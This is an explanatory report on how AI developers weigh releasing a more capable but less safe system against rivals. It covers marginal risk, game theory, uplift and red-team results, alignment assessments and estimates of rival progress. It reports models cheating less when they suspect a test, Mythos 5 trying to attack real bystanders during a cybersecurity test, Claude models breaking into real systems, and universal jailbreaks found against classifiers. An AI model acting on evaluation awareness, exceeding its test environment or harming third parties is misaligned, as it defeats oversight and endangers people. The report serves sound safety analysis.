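# Decision rules for deploying a less safe but more capable AI system under rivalry

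## The decision, the options and the terms

A company that builds an advanced AI system has to decide when to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, monitoring of how people use the system, security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy), or alignment training, which aims to make the system behave as its makers intend. Safeguards take time to build, so a system can be ready to sell before its safeguards are reliable. Meanwhile, other companies and some states are building their own systems.

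The decision is hard when a developer has finished a system more capable than anything on the market, its safety staff want a few more months, and a rival could get there first. A *rival* is any company or state that may release a comparable system. The developer can release now or *hold back*, which means delaying release until the further safety work is done. If the rival is going to release something more dangerous anyway, holding back may make the world very little safer and lose the developer its lead. But the rival can reason the same way about the developer, and if both do, the public gets two rushed systems that might otherwise have been developed more carefully.

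### The options

The options range from releasing a system to everyone to withholding it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the strategies that may suit different levels of risk. Four options are enough for most purposes.

Under full release, anyone can use the system. This brings the most revenue and the most users, including those who would abuse it.

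*Restricted release* means release to vetted users only, or with the riskiest abilities blocked. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did both in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards that hand queries on some topics to a less capable model. Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic tuned the public safeguards conservatively to release "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The usefulness lost when they block harmless requests is part of the *safety cost*, meaning the time, money, computing power or usefulness that a safeguard takes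 away. Anthropic has kept this arrangement, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. Blocking topics works mainly against people with bad intentions, and does less about a fault in the model itself because both versions use the same model.

A developer that restricts a system to internal use is still deploying it, though outsiders can't see it in use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and an internal system may be able to change code or launch training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers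 Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company late in its development, and that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from a preview version. Keeping a system in-house therefore avoids most misuse by outsiders, theft aside, but it may increase the risk of losing control of the system and may also speed up development of the next one.

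A developer can withhold a finished system, as Anthropic did with its first Claude. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the model in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and deployed it once the gap between it and publicly available systems had narrowed. A developer can also slow down earlier. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that the company had moved pretraining, the first big stage of training, from November to January to work on security and alignment. Delaying training is a different decision from withholding a finished system, although it will presumably delay the release too.

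### Three motives for keeping up

Developers give several reasons for not falling behind, often together. These reasons support different options, so it helps to consider them separately.

The most obvious is profit. A late release loses sales, and customers who settle on a rival's product may not come back. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Yet caution does not always cost money. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of the training delay, though a single jump after news of a six-week delay is weak evidence. More generally, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that a company known for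 safety may earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and recruits.

The second motive is to benefit the system's users. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of an illness that became curable only a few years later. On this view, the *delay cost*, meaning what the developer or society loses when release comes later, falls partly on patients who cannot wait. This is a serious consideration, and it would be wrong to treat it as a cover for profit. But a prompt release gives users access to one system a few months earlier, and if the rival releases something comparable, many of them will get much of the same benefit from the rival. A developer that discounts the harm from its own system because "they will release anyway" has to discount the good in the same way.

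The third motive is influence. The argument is that a careful developer must stay at the frontier to have a say in how things turn out. Part of this argument concerns research. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the worst safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. This supports having a frontier system but not obviously selling one, since the first Claude was used for safety research before it had any customers. Justifying release requires a further claim, usually that sales fund the next model, which makes the argument depend on profit.

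The other part is influence by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company publishes safety techniques that others adopt and attracts recruits whom others try to win back by copying its practices. Amodei says this works better from the lead, though to some extent from behind as well, and admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a good part of its lead for the sake of its mission. These claims come from the head of a company with a great deal to gain from the argument. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak complains that the essay never discusses incentives, even though founders, funders and employees all have strong incentives to accelerate. Influence by example also depends on the example being good, so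 a developer that weakens its safeguards to stay ahead loses some of the influence it hoped to gain by staying ahead.

### Kinds of risk

A catastrophe here means harm on a very large scale. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes it as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It cites the British government's risk register, which sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. Human extinction would also count, so the category is very wide.

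An AI system can cause harm through misuse, accidents or loss of control. Misuse is deliberate, as when someone uses the system to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. In an accident, the system fails without anyone intending harm, for instance by giving bad medical advice or writing faulty code. Loss of control means that a system operates outside anyone's control, perhaps in pursuit of goals its makers never gave it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups reliability failures and loss of control under "malfunctions", and adds a category of systemic risks such as effects on the labour market.

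The differences matter because a second dangerous system adds more to some kinds of risk than to others. A terrorist who can already get capable help from the rival's system may gain little from the developer's, but accidents increase with the number of people exposed. On loss of control, Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of disaster, a second could double it. A rival's release of a similar system is therefore a better excuse for accepting some of these risks than others.

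That excuse depends on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. *Absolute risk* is the total chance of serious harm from a system, whatever others do. *Marginal risk* is risk measured against a stated baseline. The baseline could be the world before modern AI, the developer's own previous model or the riskiest system already available, and changing it can completely change the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. From here on, the baseline is the systems that rivals have released or will release. Some companies' safety policies use the same baseline in their competitor clauses, which make safeguards depend on what rivals do.

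Marginal risk can be small even when absolute risk is very high. In the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be no less than about a tenth of the total. A reply gives the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The total chance of disaster is 99.2% with the third developer and 96% without it, so the third developer adds only about three percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, but the example supports critics' complaint that the concept excuses unacceptable risks, because a company with an 80% chance of causing a disaster could truthfully report a marginal risk of three points. The Frontier Model Forum worries about a slower version of this problem, "risk creep", in which many small increases, each acceptable alone,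 add up to a large one.

A developer choosing between release and delay needs to know the *added risk*, which is the chance of catastrophe if it releases now minus the chance if it delays. Both chances include catastrophes caused by rivals' systems.

### Expected value and games

The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a house has a 1% chance of burning down this year and the loss would be 300,000 dollars, the expected loss is 3,000 dollars. Expected value suits release decisions because it puts likely small gains and unlikely large losses on one scale. Its well-known weakness is that it treats a certain loss of 3,000 dollars and a 1% chance of losing the house as equally bad, when a family that couldn't afford to rebuild would consider the second worse. The same doubt arises about catastrophes from which there is no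 recovery.

Expected value is enough when the other side's behaviour doesn't depend on what the developer does. But rivals respond to the developer's choices, so the decision also needs game theory, the study of choices that depend on one another. Its central idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing only its own. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

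The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. In the version below, the developer and the rival each choose whether to hold back or release early. The first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the rival's. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer releases early** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

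If the rival waits, the developer gets 5 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If the rival releases early, the developer gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by waiting. Releasing early is better for the developer whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same payoffs. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to release early, which gives each of them 1, although each would get 3 if both waited.

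Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. Suppose the winner would have to live with the danger from its own hurried system, and that this cuts its payoff from 5 to 2. A developer that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back too, since 3 beats 2, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual haste remains one as well, because a developer that waits alone still gets nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The obstacle to restraint is mistrust, since each side would wait if it could be sure the other would. Promises and inspections can help far more here than in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each side would break its promise if nothing punished the breach.

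### An invented example

The calculations from here on use an invented case with invented figures. A developer can release its system now or hold it back until further safety work is done. One rival is building a comparable system.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the developer's system causes a catastrophe if the developer releases now | 2% |
| The same chance if the developer releases after further safety work | 0.5% |
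| Chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe if the rival releases it | 4% |
| Probability that the rival releases | 0.8 |
| Extra value of releasing now instead of later | 10 units |
| Loss from a catastrophe | 1,000 units |

The first three figures are absolute risks, each for one system. Gains and losses can be measured in any unit, as long as both use the same one. It matters more whose gains and losses are counted. Most of the loss of 1,000 would fall on people outside the company, so the gain of 10 should include what outsiders gain from an earlier release, excluding what they would have got from the rival anyway. A developer that weighs only its own profit against its own share of the damage will tend to find early release more attractive than the public would.

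This setup makes two simplifications. The rival's probability starts at 0.8 whatever the developer does, although a real rival might speed up if it saw the developer release, or slow down if it saw the developer wait. Every input is also an exact figure, whereas a real developer would have at best a range that people disagreed about.

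## Estimating how much safety is given up and what keeping it would cost

A developer has to build figures like the 2% and 0.5% in the invented example from parts, because catastrophes are too rare, and AI systems too new, to estimate them from past frequencies. For misuse, the parts are the chances that the system has a dangerous ability, that someone makes a serious attempt to use it, that the safeguards fail to stop them, and that the attempt then ends in catastrophe. If these are 50%, 40%, 20% and 50%, their product is 2%. If further safety work cuts the chance of safeguard failure from 20% to 5% and changes nothing else, the product falls to 0.5%.

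The errors in the four guesses also multiply. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are unrelated, some will cancel, but the product will still typically be wrong by a factor of about four, so a stated 2% might well be 0.5% or 8%. The two estimates also share three of their four parts, so an error in a shared part changes both. If serious attempts are twice as likely as the developer assumed, the estimates rise from 2% and 0.5% to 4% and 1%, and the safety given up by releasing now doubles from 1.5 percentage points to 3. The same breakdown works for loss of control, with the system itself as the attacker.

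### Capability tests

A capability test measures what a system can do, for example by having it answer virology questions or plan an experiment. Such tests are quick and repeatable, but a high score doesn't show that the system would help someone working in a laboratory. An *uplift study* measures that help directly by comparing people who have the system with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomized trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people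 in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

That result is only weak evidence against uplift because there were so few completions. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

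A developer could use the ratio as a multiplier. If novices had a 0.5% chance of causing a biological catastrophe without AI, multiplying by the pooled estimate would give a chance of about 0.7% with AI, with an interval from just under 0.4% to 1.3%. This assumes that success at a laboratory task is a good proxy for a successful attack and that results from mid-2025 models apply to their successors, and both assumptions are doubtful. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces an October 2026 reply in which Amodei cites "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and says that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

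Tests can also miss abilities. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, stress that a test gives a lower bound on ability, since users may later find better ways to draw it out. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect superintelligence to end in disaster, but this point doesn't depend on that view. Tests can also differ on how far one system is ahead of another. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that an internal Anthropic system known as Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general capability index, which is about a month's progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

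### Safeguard tests

Developers estimate how often safeguards would fail by paying people to attack them, which is called red teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system (about one in 53,000) and five in 569,000 queries to a newer version (about one in 114,000). In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

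Such numbers are useful for comparing two safeguards but hard to convert into a probability of real-world failure. Real attackers may be more skilled or patient than the hired ones, and once one of them posts a working method, anyone can use it. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with a lot of effort and automated tools. But a jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Two methods of disguising questions and answers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Treating every breach as a complete failure would therefore overstate the risk.

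### Alignment assessments

In an alignment assessment, developers look for signs that a system would act against their intentions. They place it in staged situations, read its reasoning and examine its internal workings. The staged situations are the weak point, because the system may recognize them as tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

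A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and there is less evidence on that. Anthropic reported that awareness of being in a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without that statement and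 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one rather artificial task. If a similar gap held more widely, a developer whose models could tell they were being tested would understate misconduct by a factor of about five.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. When two earlier Claude models refused to help with safety work less often than their predecessors had, AISI declined to conclude that they would never undermine such work, because the models might have recognised the test and because it covered few scenarios. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation.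 The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the scene as unreal.

Developers can also search records of their systems' past behavior, although searches can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during tests with accidental internet access. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which it found only while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as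 severe.

### The written argument

None of these tests yields a figure like 2%. The developer has to combine their results in a written argument that the risk is contained, and some companies' policies now require such an argument at regular intervals. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion about misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

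Setting out claims in this way lets critics attack each step and makes it easier to see how uncertainty adds up. If a conclusion needed eight independent claims, each 95% likely, the chance that all of them held would be only 66%. Anthropic's argument has backups, such as monitoring that should catch a misaligned model, so one false claim doesn't necessarily invalidate it. But backups that share an assumption fail together if that assumption is false, and Mowshowitz points out that by Anthropic's own account many of the other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert abilities. He also doubts that ruling out eight listed routes to disaster rules out the unlisted ones.

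In METR's outside review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing. A low rating based on limited ability provides little evidence about the risk from a more capable successor, which is usually what a developer in a race wants to release.

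In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating of the risk that AI will automate research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

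The ratings are hard to use in a calculation. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 used nearly the same words, but by August the rating had risen to "low", which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty. A reader can tell that the risk went up but not whether it doubled or grew tenfold. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers, as they say NASA does for catastrophic failure, even when a number is partly a guess. Numbers can suggest more precision than anyone has, but giving a wide range and explaining it would mostly avoid this. A developer that weighs "low" risk against revenue is already assuming some number.

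### What safeguards cost

The cost of safety is also uncertain, and the best recent measurements are of classifiers that filter out dangerous requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's first classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In a trial on live traffic, the newest system flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those were presumably dangerous, so the share wrongly flagged is lower. The newest system needs less than a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate version, which needed about 50% more than the first classifiers. It therefore needs less than 4% of the computing power of the first classifiers. If 23% is a fair starting point, the newest system adds a little under 1% to the cost of running the model, but this estimate is rough because the measurements come from different set-ups.

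This safeguard has therefore become much cheaper and harder to bypass, but safety as a whole may not be getting cheaper. Fable 5's safeguards, released later, triggered in up to 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with 0.05% of traffic, since a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's safeguards cover more topics, but it suggests that more capable models need broader filters, which may offset the savings. Oversight may also become more expensive, since AISI finds that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

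Lost customers and lost time are harder to measure. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei lists strong biological safeguards among the measures that were "very costly to us commercially" but gives no figure. Anthropic's training delay of six weeks or more gives an idea of the time involved, though one company's choice doesn't establish how much time the work needs.

A developer under competitive pressure should ask which safeguard is missing. If it is a tested filter that would add 1% to computing costs, competition is a poor reason to leave it out. If it would require months of alignment research with an uncertain result, the delay is a real drawback and the choice is much harder.

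### Why a favourable estimate needs a discount

Most of the errors described so far make the estimate too low. Tests miss abilities, systems may behave better when a situation looks like a test, and searches overlook incidents. The people making the estimate also work for a company that wants to release the system. Collman and colleagues argue that developers have strong incentives to play down the risks, and Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will move the threshold. Distrust of low estimates can go too far, because safety staff can also exaggerate, and METR eventually agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low.

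An unbiased developer would still need to discount its estimate if several others faced the same choice. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when several well-meaning parties can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do good. Whether the action is taken then depends on the most optimistic party.

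Suppose a release is worth -1 to the world, so nobody should make it. Each developer's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and each releases if its estimate is above zero. A developer releases wrongly if its estimate is more than one standard deviation too high, which happens about 16% of the time. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance that all five correctly hold back is 0.84^5, or 42%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 58%. The highest of the five estimates averages about +0.16, so the most optimistic developer will typically think the release is mildly beneficial. If commercial interest also raised every estimate by 0.5, the chance of a wrong release would be 31% with one developer and 84% with five.

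Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that the parties share their evidence and reasoning, that each discount its own estimate to allow for the curse, or that each defer to the group. The table shows versions of these remedies applied to the example and to a release whose true value is +1.

| Rule | Someone releases when the true value is -1 | Someone releases when the true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
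| One developer, acting alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any of five may release if its estimate is above 0 | 58% | Over 99% |
| Any of five may release if its estimate is above 0.8 | 17% | 99% |
| Release only if at least three of five estimates are above 0 | 3% | 97% |
| Release only if the average of five estimates is above 0 | 1% | 99% |

Rivals have reasons to keep evidence secret, even if sharing it is the best option in theory. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR much of its internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative because it said this could help other developers go faster. Pooling evidence also reduces error less when developers make the same mistakes, as they might if their models all recognise the same kinds of test. If the errors in the five estimates had a correlation of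 0.5, the chance of at least one wrong release without pooling would fall from 58% to about 41%, but the chance of error after averaging the estimates would rise from 1% to 10%.

A developer can apply the discount without anyone's cooperation, and judging by the table, few good releases are lost when five developers could all make one. More are lost when only one developer can. A lone developer with a bar of 0.8 would pass up a release worth +1 about 42% of the time, compared with 16% without the discount. Deferring to a majority has a similar drawback, because the majority may know less about the system than its maker does. The best objection to applying the curse to AI at all is probably that developers with different systems aren't judging the same action, so the one with the best safeguards may be right to release when the others would be wrong. Better safeguards justify a more favorable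 estimate, but the developer's measurements of them still contain errors.

Under rivalry, a discount protects the public much less when only one developer applies it than when all five do. If one developer raises its bar to 0.8 and the others don't, the chance of a wrong release falls only from 58% to 52%, although the discount still makes that developer's own estimate more accurate.

### Recording a range with reasons

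A developer can keep the uncertainty in view by writing down a few cases, how likely each one is, and why. For the invented example, the record might look like this:

| Case | Weight | Risk if released now | Risk after further work | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 0.5% | 0.25% | The system gives attackers little help and the filters mostly hold |
| Middle | 40% | 1.5% | 0.5% | The help is real and skilled attackers sometimes get through |
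| High | 20% | 6% | 1% | The filters have serious holes that the tests missed but further work would find |

The weighted averages are 2% now and 0.5% after further work, the same figures as in the original example. An expected-value calculation needs these averages, and using the middle case alone would have understated the present risk. Further work removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, 1 of which comes from the high case, which the developer thinks is only 20% likely.

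The record is more useful if staff write down their estimates separately before discussing them, since otherwise the first or most senior person to speak may determine everyone's estimate. It should include any outside reviewer's estimate beside the company's own and list the evidence that would change the weights. Starting from a recent assessment also helps. METR (2026) found periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. The same record can include estimates of what keeping that safety would require, with ranges for computing power, wrongly refused requests and weeks of delay.

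The reasons matter because two identical ranges can support different decisions. Suppose the 6% risk in the high case came from hidden misalignment rather than holes in the filters, and the planned work would not help find it. The average risk of releasing now would still be 2%. But after the work, the high case would stay at 6% and the average would fall only to 1.5%, so the delay would reduce the average risk by half a percentage point instead of one and a half.

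## Judging how close rivals are and how careful they will be

The invented example gives the rival an 80% chance of releasing and its system a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer has less evidence for these figures than for its own system's 2%, because it can't run tests inside the rival's company or read its incident logs. It helps to estimate separately what the rival can build, when it will release, how strong its safeguards will be, and whether its plans depend on what the developer does. Otherwise, "close behind" could describe both a careful rival two months behind and a careless one that is nearly ready, even though they call for different decisions.

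### What the rival can build

Public test scores are the easiest evidence to get. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In its data up to May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 155 and 160. Epoch AI equates eight points with about four months of progress, so about two months separated the four models. Their error ranges overlapped, so their order is uncertain. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method that gives better-justified error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models.

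*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published in December by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives more recent scores on the company's own version of the index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 lists them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Anthropic's public models had gained 9.5 points in the five months since Fable 5, so at that rate a three-point lead equals six or seven weeks of progress. Part of that lead may come from the test set-up, since Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

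The lead also shifts between companies. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and that each company took the lead after its own speed-up. If so, a rival's past pace is a poor guide to its progress over the next year.

### How far behind open-weight models are

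Some rivals publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download and run them. Estimates of how far these open-weight models trail the best closed models range from three to ten months, largely because the methods differ.

*How far behind are open models* measures the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open model matching it, using 17 benchmarks (standard tests) and about 110 comparisons. The gap is 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. Some open models have probably trained on the public questions or very similar ones, so the public figure may be too low. But the private figure may be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting firms, which can degrade performance.

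Other estimates range from a general index to tests of one kind of ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied one general index to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of abilities. AISI tested hacking skills, as did Epoch AI in an October study listed on its *Open-weight models* page.

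| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, one general index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several abilities, April 2026 | About 8 months |
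| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

A developer should use the row closest to the danger it is worried about. For hacking, 4–7 months is a fair estimate of the gap, which AISI found had narrowed from 6–10 months for earlier models.

All these figures measure how old the closed models are that today's open models can match, whereas a developer wants to know when a rival will match the system it has just finished. Open models haven't yet matched the newest closed models, so nobody can measure those gaps yet. Trend lines don't solve the problem. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended the line for one benchmark until the gap reached zero on the date in its title, then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks to warn readers against believing the result. In October, open models were still at least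 six months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index.

A rival can also be dangerous without catching up. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer worried about a particular ability should estimate when the rival will have that ability, which may be well before the rival catches up overall.

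### What stays hidden

Public scores leave out unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three from Anthropic, dated August, September and November 2026, which scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3, according to 凤凰网. The last is almost seven points above Fable 5.2, or three to four months of progress at the recent pace. OpenAI also has an unreleased model, but Anthropic has no score for it. Some internal models never reach the market. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic meant Model 2, the research system described in its August risk report, for internal use only.

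This makes it easy to compare the wrong models. If Anthropic compared its best internal model with OpenAI's best public one, it would see a lead of about ten points, or five months. The lead between the public products is three points, and the lead between the internal models is unknown and could be negative. Outsiders who compare only public products can overestimate or underestimate the internal lead.

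Companies have begun to reveal more. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The figures also showed how late outsiders can learn of a company's progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since February than in 2022–2025, which nobody outside the company could have measured until the data appeared nine months later.

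It is hard to tell from loss which company is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that different training data and ways of splitting up text give different scores, so two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Loss also doesn't capture what a model learns in later training. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's example of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index.

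Outsiders without inside knowledge used to rely mainly on computing power, which they can roughly estimate from chips, spending and model size. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the further remark that many used "considerably less". A reply in that thread notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Willison (2025) reproduces an earlier correction from a writer whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model. Epoch AI's estimate for that model, 3.3 × 10^25, fits the correction, so careful outside estimates can be about right.

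The larger problem is that training compute no longer tracks ability closely. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.4 with an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5 with 4.2 × 10^24, less than a hundredth as much. The Grok estimate is speculative, but it would have to be more than 100 times too high to close that gap. A developer that assumes a rival must match its computing power could therefore dismiss a serious competitor. Chips still matter, and Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But a rival's chips are a better guide to how many experiments it can run than to what its next model can do.

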